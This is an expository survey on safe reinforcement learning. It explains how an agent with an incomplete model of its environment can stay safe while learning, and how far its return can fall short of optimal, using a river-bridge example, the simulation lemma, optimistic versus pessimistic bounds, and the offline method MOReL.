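# Safe learning with near-optimality guarantees: how far an agent with an incomplete model can fall short of the optimal value

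## What it means to be safe and near-optimal while learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the results of its actions. The agent could be a robot that learns to walk by trying out gaits, or a program that adjusts a patient's dose from one visit to the next. It starts with an incomplete model of how its surroundings respond and can improve that model only by acting, so it has to act before it knows what its actions do.

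An agent with an incomplete model may earn much less reward than it could with full knowledge, and it may do something disastrous while learning. Researchers have proved bounds on both problems, but they use "safe" and "near-optimal" for guarantees of very different strength.

### The decision problem

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ from a set $S$ and picks an action $a$ from a set $A$. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps later.

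A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value any policy achieves from $s$. The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ is $V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, which is never negative. A policy is "near-optimal" if its shortfall is small.

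If the agent knew the transition probabilities, and the states and actions were few enough to list, it could compute the best policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives dynamic programming as the method, which builds up the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A learning agent has to estimate the probabilities, and these estimates make up its learned model. In the simplest case, they are observed frequencies. If the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ forty times and landed in $s'$ on ten of them, it estimates the probability as a quarter, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries. It has no estimate for an action it has never tried.

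In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) assume that the agent knows every reward in advance and that dangerous actions have negative rewards. The agent can still end up in danger, because an action that is harmless in itself may lead to a state where every remaining option is harmful. Their example is a tightrope walker who has just lost balance and has not yet fallen, but can no longer avoid falling.

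### The bridge

A very small MDP illustrates the problem. An agent stands on a river bank, where staying put gives a reward of 0.2 per step. It can also cross a bridge that nobody has tried. Crossing gives no reward on that step. It then leads with probability $p$ to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to a pit that gives 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

Staying forever is worth $0.2 / (1 - 0.9) = 2$. The good place is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ to an agent already there, and 9 to an agent that arrives one step from now, so crossing is worth $9p$. Crossing is therefore better when $p$ exceeds $2/9$, or about 0.22. If $p$ is one half, crossing is worth 4.5, and an agent that stays falls short by 2.5. If $p$ is 0.1, crossing is worth 0.9, and an agent that crosses falls short by 1.1.

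The agent does not know $p$, and it cannot learn $p$ by staying. After a million steps on the bank it knows a great deal about the bank, and its learned model of the bridge is as empty as it was at the start. (A later section proves that no learner without prior information can do well for every $p$.)

The pit is a trap, a state from which good outcomes are out of reach whatever the agent does next. Suppose the pit had a ladder that returned the agent to the bank after one step in the pit. A failed crossing would then leave the agent with $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$ instead of 2. It could keep trying the bridge, losing 0.38 with each fall, until it had a decent estimate of $p$. Much of the classical theory of exploration in effect assumes such a ladder everywhere. This assumption is called ergodicity, and it means that from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other. Moldovan and Abbeel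 (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before exploring to any reasonable extent.

From here on, falling into the pit counts as a safety violation.

### Safe during learning, or only afterwards

If an engineer puts the agent back on the bank after every fall, then after a thousand trials it will know $p$ quite well. If $p$ is low, its final policy will be to stay put, which is perfectly safe, but it may have fallen in several hundred times while learning. Those falls are harmless in a simulator, but they could damage a real robot.

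Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, argue that robots need safety both in the finished controller, because people have to certify it, and during learning, because hardware is expensive. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tabulate algorithms by whether they are proven safe during training or only after convergence. Among the algorithms in their table that learn by live interaction and limit the expected total cost, only one is proven safe during training. Of the eight that must respect a fixed limit at every step, seven are proven safe during training, but only one of those seven is also proven near-optimal.

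An agent can also learn from a fixed set of old records, which makes training trivially safe because the agent never touches the real system. This works if the records are good enough. For the agent on the bank, they would have to include crossings made by others.

Learning on the real system, by contrast, means accepting some poor performance. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, draw the line where most of this literature draws it: a learner may earn too little for a while, but it has to satisfy the safety constraint in every episode. (An episode is one run of the task, after which the agent starts again.)

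### Three strengths of safety

The weakest common promise concerns an average. Give each step a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and require

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

for some budget $d$. An MDP with such a budget attached is a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a later section. The form is popular because the cost adds up exactly as the reward does, so the same algorithms can handle both.

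However, the expected cost doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, with no discounting and a budget of 1. One policy commits exactly one violation in every episode. Another commits none in 99% of episodes and one on every step in the remaining 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both are within budget, but the first is certain to commit a violation in any given episode, while the second has a 1% chance of doing so.

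A stronger promise limits the chance of any violation in the episode:

$$\Pr\big(\text{no violation at any step of the episode}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two forms are related but not equivalent. Wachi and colleagues state that the chance of at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations, so a designer who wants $\delta = 0.01$ can set the (undiscounted) budget to 0.01. This guarantees the 1% limit but can rule out policies that meet it. The second policy above meets the limit, but its expected number of violations is a hundred times the budget.

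The strongest of the three guarantees is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never commits a safety violation. Roderick and colleagues require this because a single dangerous action in health care or driving can be catastrophic.

The label on a safety guarantee is a poor guide to how often an agent will violate its constraints. In Brunke and colleagues' scheme, the "probabilistic" level of safety applies to each time step separately. At 99% per step, and with independent steps, an agent gets through 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. "Safe throughout training" is also ambiguous. Mestres and colleagues show that, with high probability, every policy their method produces during training satisfies its constraint up to a small margin. But if the constraint allows a 1% chance of violation per episode, a thousand episodes at that limit will contain about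 ten violations even though the guarantee holds.

### Why a small fixed risk does not stay small

Suppose that each step carries a risk of at least $\epsilon$, however safely the agent has behaved so far. The chance of at least one violation within $n$ steps is then at least

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With a risk of one in a thousand per step, this comes to 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99% after 5,000, and it tends to 100% as $n$ grows. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a more general version, in which the risk may vary from step to step and the steps need not be independent. If the risk at step $k$ is at least $\epsilon_k$ on every history without a violation so far, and the sum $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots$ is infinite, a violation is certain to happen eventually. This is because the chance of avoiding a violation for $n$ steps is at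 most the product of the factors $(1-\epsilon_k)$, which is at most $e^{-(\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_n)}$, and that goes to zero as $n$ grows.

So the risk per step must shrink fast enough for the agent to have a chance of surviving forever. If the risk at step $k$ is $1/(k+1)$, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, so the chance of surviving forever is zero even though the risk per step approaches zero. If the risk is $1/(k+1)^2$, the agent has an even chance of surviving forever.

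This qualifies a warning by Roderick and colleagues that an agent which is merely safe "with high probability" at each step will take a dangerous action with probability 1 in the long run. A limit on the risk per step doesn't make that outcome certain, because the true risk may be lower than the limit and may fall over time. The warning still holds for guarantees, since a limit of 1% per step doesn't by itself ensure any level of safety over a long life.

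Checking that an agent will stay safe over its whole lifetime takes more computation than checking one step ahead. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off for control systems with random disturbances. Controllers that keep the immediate risk low run fast but let small risks accumulate. Controllers that look far ahead must account for a number of possible trajectories that often grows exponentially with the horizon, and estimating the probability of rare accidents takes many samples. The paper's method tracks the long-term probability of staying safe and constrains how that probability may change from one moment to the next.

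Confidence in the learning process falls in the same way, but this is easier to remedy. Mestres and colleagues update their policy $K$ times. If the estimates behind each update can mislead with probability $\bar\delta$, their guarantee for the whole run holds with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. Being 95% sure over 1,000 updates therefore requires $\bar\delta = 0.00005$, rather than the 0.05 that suffices for one update. The number of trial runs per update grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar\delta$, and by their formula the number needed to estimate the constraint rises by a factor of about 2.6. If the learner never stops updating, no fixed $\bar\delta$ is small enough, and $\bar\delta$ would have to shrink with every update.

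### Three forms of near-optimality

Guarantees about the shortfall also come in three main forms. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, present the first two together for an agent that learns in episodes. Here $\Delta_k$ is the shortfall of the agent's policy in episode $k$.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds the number $N_\varepsilon$ of bad episodes, meaning those in which $\Delta_k$ exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $N_\varepsilon$ stays below a polynomial in the number of states and actions, the episode length, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. If the agent's experience isn't divided into episodes, the guarantee bounds the number of bad steps instead.

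Regret is the total shortfall over $T$ episodes, $R(T) = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T$. It usually grows with $T$, and the aim is to make it grow more slowly than $T$, typically like $\sqrt{T}$, so that the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

Regret is the total shortfall, so ten episodes with a shortfall of 1 and a thousand episodes with a shortfall of 0.01 both give a regret of 10. The PAC count is the number of episodes whose shortfall exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is ten in the first case and zero in the second. In a drug trial, an example from Dann and colleagues, a few severe complications can give the same regret as many mild side effects, and an algorithm with the best possible regret bound may keep giving some patients the worst treatment forever, at longer and longer intervals. PAC guarantees don't count errors below the tolerance, so the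 agent may fall short by $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves both slower-than-linear *expected* regret and a finite PAC count at small tolerances, even on the simplest problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. To keep expected regret low on all such problems, the agent must return to each option infinitely often. If one of the options does harm with some fixed probability each time, the agent is then certain to do harm eventually. They propose Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of bad episodes at every tolerance simultaneously. It implies convergence to the optimal policy and a good regret bound, both with high probability, but it has no safety condition either.

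The third form covers only the agent's final policy. For example, with high probability the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) satisfies the constraint in every episode, stops after finitely many episodes, and is nearly optimal when it stops. Until then it may earn almost no reward. Wendl and colleagues criticise earlier work on this point and bound the regret of their own method instead. The final policy matters most for a factory that can set aside a month for training, while regret matters more for a clinic that treats patients throughout. Convergence to a policy that no small adjustment can improve is weaker than all three forms and puts no limit on the shortfall. Mestres and colleagues prove roughly this kind of convergence.

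All of these definitions compare the agent with the best policy from some starting point, and the choice of starting point matters a great deal when the agent cannot restart. The PAC count for such an agent compares it, at each step, with the best it could do from its *current* state. This measure can rate a reckless agent far above a careful one. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and the agent crosses at once and falls. It has made one bad step, but its shortfall is zero from then on, because the optimal value is 0 and the agent earns 0. If $p$ is 0.5 and an agent stays on the bank, every step it takes counts as a bad step, forever.

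Roderick and colleagues' criterion, Safe-PAC-MDP, deals with this by requiring that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action. It also replaces the optimal value with a safe optimum, the best value available to policies that never leave the region from which a safe way back exists. On the bank, the safe optimum for any $p$ below 1 is 2, the value of staying, even if $p$ is 0.99 and crossing would have been worth 8.91.

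## How the shortfall from the optimal value is bounded

A PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes with a large shortfall, and a regret guarantee limits the total shortfall, so a proof of either starts by bounding the shortfall of a single policy. An agent that plans with a learned model can fall short for four reasons. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, its model is slightly wrong even where it has plenty of data, its planner may miss the best policy for that model, and it knows almost nothing about some actions. The bound is the sum of four terms, one for each reason.

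Here, every reward lies between 0 and $R$, and the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. A policy that earned $R$ on every step would be worth $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$, so no value exceeds this. The examples use $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the bound is 10.

### Planning a limited number of steps ahead

Let $V_H^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects in its first $H$ steps from $s$. Whatever it collects later is worth at most

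$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty} \gamma^t R = \frac{\gamma^H R}{1-\gamma}.$$

Rewards are never negative, so the full value lies between $V_H^{\pi}(s)$ and $V_H^{\pi}(s) + \gamma^H R/(1-\gamma)$. This last term is the truncation error.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, turn the bound into a planning horizon. The truncation error stays below $\varepsilon$ if

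$$H \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this formula gives 70 steps, slightly more than the 66 found by solving $10 \times 0.9^H \le 0.01$ directly. Seven more steps halve the truncation error, so it is rarely the hardest part of the shortfall to reduce.

### The simulation lemma

The second term comes from errors in the learned transition probabilities. The simulation lemma, which also goes back to Kearns and Singh, bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two MDPs that have the same states, actions and rewards, but where one uses the true transition probabilities $P$ and the other the learned ones $\hat P$.

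The proof measures the error at a state-action pair by the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states:

$$\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1 = \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le e.$$

If two outcomes are equally likely and the model gives them probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the distance is 0.002. Only 0.001 of the probability is misplaced, but the sum counts it twice, once as excess on the first outcome and once as missing from the second.

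Let $D_h$ be the largest difference, over all states, between the true and the modelled value of the policy with $h$ steps to go. With no steps to go there is no difference, so $D_0 = 0$. With $h$ steps to go and action $a$ chosen, the immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[ P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s') - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{h-1}(s') \Big].$$

Adding and subtracting $P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h-1}(s')$ splits this into two sums:

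$$\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[V_{h-1}(s') - \hat V_{h-1}(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\hat V_{h-1}(s').$$

The first sum is an average of differences that are each at most $D_{h-1}$. In the second, the bracketed differences add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every $\hat V_{h-1}(s')$ changes nothing. These values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. If the constant is the midpoint of that range, what remains is never larger in size than $R/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the second sum is at most $e$ times that. Therefore

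$$D_h \le \gamma D_{h-1} + \frac{\gamma R e}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Applying this over and over produces the geometric series $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, which never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. For every horizon, however long,

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{\gamma R e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $e = 0.002$ the right-hand side is 0.09. If the agent also has to estimate the rewards, with an error of at most $\epsilon_R$, the right-hand side increases by $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

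One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the value that can be lost when the agent moves to a state the model did not predict. The other reflects the number of steps on which this can happen. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) derives the squared factor differently, by tracking the probability of being in each state. After $t$ steps, the real and simulated probabilities differ by at most $t$ times the one-step error. Discounting and summing these bounds gives a factor of $\sum_t t\gamma^t = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

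### Adding the terms up

The lemma gives no useful bound for a pair the agent has never tried. The $L_1$ distance for such a pair could be anything up to 2, and for $e = 2$ the formula gives 90, nine times the highest possible value. So the agent plans with the learned probabilities only for known pairs and makes an assumption about the rest.

An optimistic agent assumes that every unknown state-action pair leads to an imaginary state that gives reward $R$ forever. Let $M$ be the real process, $M^+$ the real process with this assumption, and $\hat M^+$ the learned model with the same assumption. $M^+$ and $\hat M^+$ are identical on unknown pairs and differ by at most $e$ on known pairs, so the simulation lemma applies to them everywhere.

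Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ the planner's policy, which the agent follows for $H$ steps before it plans again. Write $m$ for the bound in the lemma, $\eta$ for the optimisation slack, and $p(\pi)$ for the escape probability of $\pi$ in the real process. Then, from any state:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^*(M) &\le V_H^{\pi^*}(M) + \tfrac{\gamma^H R}{1-\gamma} && \text{(truncation)}\\
V_H^{\pi^*}(M) &\le V_H^{\pi^*}(M^+) && \text{(optimism only raises values)}\\
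V_H^{\pi^*}(M^+) &\le V_H^{\pi^*}(\hat M^+) + m && \text{(simulation lemma for } \pi^*)\\
V_H^{\pi^*}(\hat M^+) &\le V_H^{\hat\pi}(\hat M^+) + \eta && \text{(planner within } \eta \text{ of the best)}\\
V_H^{\hat\pi}(\hat M^+) &\le V_H^{\hat\pi}(M^+) + m && \text{(simulation lemma for } \hat\pi)\\
V_H^{\hat\pi}(M^+) &\le V_H^{\hat\pi}(M) + p(\hat\pi)\,\tfrac{R}{1-\gamma} && \text{(same until an escape)}\\
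V_H^{\hat\pi}(M) &\le V^{\hat\pi}(M) && \text{(later rewards are not negative)}
\end{aligned}$$

The sixth line holds because $M^+$ and $M$ behave identically until the agent reaches an unknown pair. If that happens, the two can differ by no more than the maximum value. Chaining the lines gives the optimistic form of the bound:

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^H R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R e}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \eta + p(\hat\pi)\,\frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

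The model error enters twice because the model's estimates can be wrong for two different policies. The estimate may be 0.09 too low for the optimal policy and 0.09 too high for another, so the planner may choose the other policy although it is up to 0.18 worse. A planner that looks for the highest modelled value will also tend to pick policies whose values are overestimated. The truncation error enters only once, by lowering the planned value of the optimal policy, because ignoring what the agent earns after step $H$ can only make a policy look worse than it is.

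With $H = 66$, $e = 0.002$, a slack of 0.05 and an escape probability of 0.01, the bound is

$$0.01 + 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.34,$$

or 3.4% of the maximum of 10.

This sum uses the real escape probability, but the agent can only estimate it from its model. The model misplaces up to 0.001 of the probability on each step, so over 66 steps the modelled and real paths diverge with a probability of up to about 0.06. If the agent estimates an escape probability of 0.01, the real one may be 0.07, which would make the last term 0.7 instead of 0.1.

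### The effect of a longer horizon

The next table varies the discount factor and keeps $e$, the slack and the escape probability the same as before. In each row, $H$ is long enough to keep the truncation error at 0.01.

| $\gamma$ | Steps planned | Model error, both times | Escape term | Whole bound | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 20 |
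| 0.99 | 917 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 20.9 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 1,998 | 10 | 2,008 | 1,000 |

As the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the maximum value grows tenfold and the model error grows 110-fold. In the last row the bound is twice the maximum value, so it doesn't rule out any possible shortfall. Bringing the model error at 0.99 back to 0.18 would require an $e$ 110 times smaller, and therefore roughly 12,000 times as many tries of each pair. The table also slightly understates the difficulty of long horizons, because an escape probability of 1% is much harder to achieve over 917 steps than over 66.

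Part of the growth comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument misplaces another $e/2$ of the probability on every step, even if that probability has already gone astray. With $e = 0.002$ the argument has misplaced all of it after 1,000 steps, and it carries on regardless. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the real process and the model place on the same states. At least a fraction $1 - e/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-e/2)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. With known rewards this leads to

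$$\big|V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi}\big| \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}.$$

A two-state example attains this bound exactly. The agent actually stays forever in a state with reward 1, but in the model it has probability $e/2$ per step of moving to a state with reward 0. The modelled value equals the true value under a slightly lower discount factor.

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound improves only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.0892. At 0.999 the bound for a single policy falls from 999 to about 500, but the shortfall bound is twice that, 999.5 out of a possible 1,000. Lobel and Parr's example shows that the bound for a single policy cannot be improved, but it leaves open whether the doubled bound could be smaller.

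### Recent refinements

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from how the agent trains its model, because better analysis of the same error can add little. Other recent work changes how the error is defined.

The lemma above uses the worst $L_1$ error over all state-action pairs. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) instead uses the average error over a distribution of states and the actions the policy takes in them. Large model errors in states the policy seldom visits then add little to the bound. However, an agent can measure this average only on data that resemble what the policy will encounter, and a newly planned policy may reach states unlike those in the data.

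For a robot with continuous positions, the $L_1$ distance is often useless. If the true next position is certain and the model predicts, with equal certainty, a point one millimetre away, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 2, the maximum. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures the physical distance between the true and predicted positions, for deterministic dynamics. Its theorem assumes that small differences don't grow too fast. If one step can stretch a difference by a factor $L_f$, and a change of position can change the policy's action by a factor $L_\pi$, the theorem requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, small differences must grow by less than about 11% per step, a condition that a robot in the middle of a fall probably violates.

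Other work uses the fact that misplaced probability does little harm if all the states the agent might reach have similar values. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the means of two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 differ by at most $6\sigma h + 8h^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the first distribution, and $h$ is the Hellinger distance between the two, another measure of how far apart they are. For $h = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.03 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 0.0008 if $\sigma$ is 0.

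*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) applies this comparison to the values of the next states and derives a regret bound that depends on the variance of the policies' total reward and hardly at all on the episode's length. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) explains that "horizon-free" here means the bound grows only with the logarithm of the episode's length. These bounds assume a total reward of at most 1 per episode, however long the episode is, so they don't remove the growth of the maximum value in the table above.

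*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that picks one of several candidate actions by simulating what follows. With total reward between 0 and 1, the simulation error after $H$ steps is at most $H$ times the one-step error, and never more than 1. An agent that predicts the final reward directly, with error $\varepsilon_w$, loses at most $2\varepsilon_w$, with no factor of $H$. The factor of 2 remains because the agent may overestimate the action it picks and underestimate the best one. Whether direct prediction is better depends on how accurately the agent can learn to predict the reward, and the bound takes that accuracy as given.

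### How proofs divide the tolerance

A proof normally runs in the opposite direction, starting from a tolerance and giving each term a share of it. To keep the shortfall below 0.4 with four equal shares, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ needs a horizon of 44 steps, an $e$ of at most 0.0011, a slack of at most 0.1 and an escape probability of at most 0.01.

Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, allow one $\varepsilon$ for truncation and another for model error. Their agent must also keep its expected cost within a budget $d$. The same two errors affect its cost estimates, so it plans with a budget of $d - 2\varepsilon$. Their threshold for a worthwhile chance of exploration is an escape probability of $\varepsilon$ divided by the maximum value, where the escape term reaches $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a maximum value of 10, the threshold is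 0.01, as in the example.

They also quote the accuracy that Kearns and Singh's original lemma requires. Each transition probability must be correct to within a constant times $(\varepsilon/(STG))^2$, where $S$ is the number of states, $T$ the horizon and $G$ the maximum value. With ten states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about five ten-billionths, ignoring the constant. The later form of the lemma keeps the same error below 0.1 if $e$ is at most 0.0022. Both conditions are sufficient, so the original one requires far more precision than an agent needs.

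The planner's slack usually gets a small share of the allowed shortfall, because an agent can reduce it by computing for longer, without taking any risk. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns to reach every state that it can discover step by step within about $L$ steps of its starting point. It should take at most $\varepsilon$ steps more than necessary on average, and its planner works to a precision of $\varepsilon/(6L)$. *CyberWorld* (2026), which studies learned models for defending computer networks, assumes a planner that finds the exact best policy for the model, so only the two model errors remain in the bound.

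Truncation is as easy to reduce as slack. Reducing the model error requires more data from state-action pairs the agent already visits. The escape term is harder to reduce, because the agent has to learn about pairs it has rarely or never tried.

### What changes under pessimism

A pessimistic agent assumes that every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays 0 forever. Call the real process with this assumption $M^-$. The derivation uses the same steps, but the assumption now lowers values, so the escape term moves to a different line:

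$$\begin{aligned}
V^*(M) &\le V_H^{\pi^*}(M) + \tfrac{\gamma^H R}{1-\gamma}\\
V_H^{\pi^*}(M) &\le V_H^{\pi^*}(M^-) + p(\pi^*)\,\tfrac{R}{1-\gamma}\\
V_H^{\pi^*}(M^-) &\le V_H^{\hat\pi}(M^-) + 2m + \eta\\
V_H^{\hat\pi}(M^-) &\le V_H^{\hat\pi}(M) \le V^{\hat\pi}(M)
\end{aligned}$$

The pessimistic form of the bound is therefore

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^H R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R e}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \eta + p(\pi^*)\,\frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

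The only change is from $p(\hat\pi)$ to $p(\pi^*)$. An escape probability of 0.01 again gives a total of 0.34, but now the *optimal* policy must have this low escape probability.

Under optimism, the term depends on how likely the agent's own policy is to escape, meaning to try an unknown state-action pair. If escape is unlikely, the shortfall is small. If it is likely, the agent will probably soon try an unknown pair and learn something about it. Suppose a pair counts as known after $N$ tries. The agent can then visit each pair at most $N$ times while it is unknown, so it cannot keep escaping forever. The resulting guarantee limits the number of bad steps. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) state in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that they do not limit when the agent acts poorly or how poorly it acts.

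Under pessimism, $p(\pi^*)$ depends on where the optimal policy would go, and the agent may never go there. In the river example, the pessimistic agent values the untried bridge at 0 and staying at 2, so it stays. If the bridge is certain to hold, the optimal policy crosses at once, $p(\pi^*)$ is 1, and the agent falls short by $9 - 2 = 7$. The agent can infer that its shortfall is at most 7, because even an optimistic agent would value crossing at only 9. But it cannot find out whether the shortfall is actually 7 or 0 without crossing.

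A safe learner is in this position whenever an unknown pair might be a trap. It can be optimistic about rewards, but it must treat an untested action as dangerous until there is evidence that the action is safe. If the optimal policy uses such an action, the learner's own cautious experience may never reduce the escape term. The information then has to come from outside, for example from other people's records or from a known resemblance to something the agent can safely try. Roderick and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge, an agent cannot have a safety guarantee even for its first step. Alternatively, a theorem can compare the agent with a weaker optimum that avoids the pairs the agent cannot safely learn about.

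Tarbouriech and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their agent has a reset action that returns it to the start from any state, so it can try everything without getting stuck.

### MOReL: pessimism with other people's data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) applies the pessimistic form to an agent that learns only from a fixed set of records. The agent fits a model to the records, then marks a pair as known if it can guarantee that the model misplaces at most $\alpha$ of the probability there, and as unknown otherwise. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives the worst possible reward at every step. The agent then looks for the best policy in this model.

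Rewards in their paper run from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, so the range $R$ is $2R_{\max}$, and $e$ is $2\alpha$. Averaged over starting states, the shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon_\pi + \frac{4R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0) + \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

The first term is the slack and the third is the doubled model error, as above. The second term is new and arises because the agent also has to estimate where episodes start. $D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)$ is the share of the starting probability that the agent assigns to the wrong states.

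In the last term, $T$ is the time at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair, or infinity if it never does. This term is sharper than a plain escape probability because it gives less weight to later escapes. Suppose the optimal policy always takes 30 steps to reach an unknown pair. Its escape probability within 66 steps is 1, so with a maximum value of 10 the plain bound is useless. But $0.9^{30}$ is about 0.042, so Kidambi and colleagues' term is only 0.42.

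The theorem also compares the learned policy with the old policy that produced the records. Given enough data, every pair that the old policy uses becomes known, so for that policy $T$ is infinite and the escape term vanishes. The learned policy can then be worse than the old one by at most the slack plus a sampling error that shrinks as the records grow. For a clinic or a factory, this guarantee may well matter more than closeness to the optimum.

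Kidambi and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. For discount factors close to 1, they construct a problem in which the records miss some of the actions that the optimal policy needs. Any learner restricted to those records has to guess at those actions, and its shortfall matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. Neither better planning nor more records of the same kind would reduce this part of the shortfall.

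The MOReL experiments use four simulated walking and hopping robots, with five sets of records for each and about a million steps per set. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 cases, and the next best method had it in 5. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because no one can guarantee that a neural network is as accurate as the definition of a known pair requires. The practical version instead trains four networks and marks a pair as unknown if their predictions disagree by more than a hand-set threshold, although the networks can agree and still be wrong. Even so, the value of the policy in the pessimistic model never rose far above its value in the simulator, as the theory predicts.

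Without pessimism, the same planner reached results comparable to some earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, apparently because it had begun to exploit errors in the model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the HALT construction, but ends the run with a reward of zero instead of MOReL's large penalty.

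A comparison by Kidambi and colleagues bears directly on the term for the optimal policy's escapes. They ran MOReL on records from a partly trained policy and on equally many records from an untrained policy that moved at random. The hopping robot scored 3,642 with the first set and 2,354 with the second, and the four-legged "Ant" scored 3,663 and 1,001. Random movement probably covers little of what a good walker does, and a pessimistic planner will not go beyond its records to find the rest.

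## Explore optimistically and accept mistakes early on

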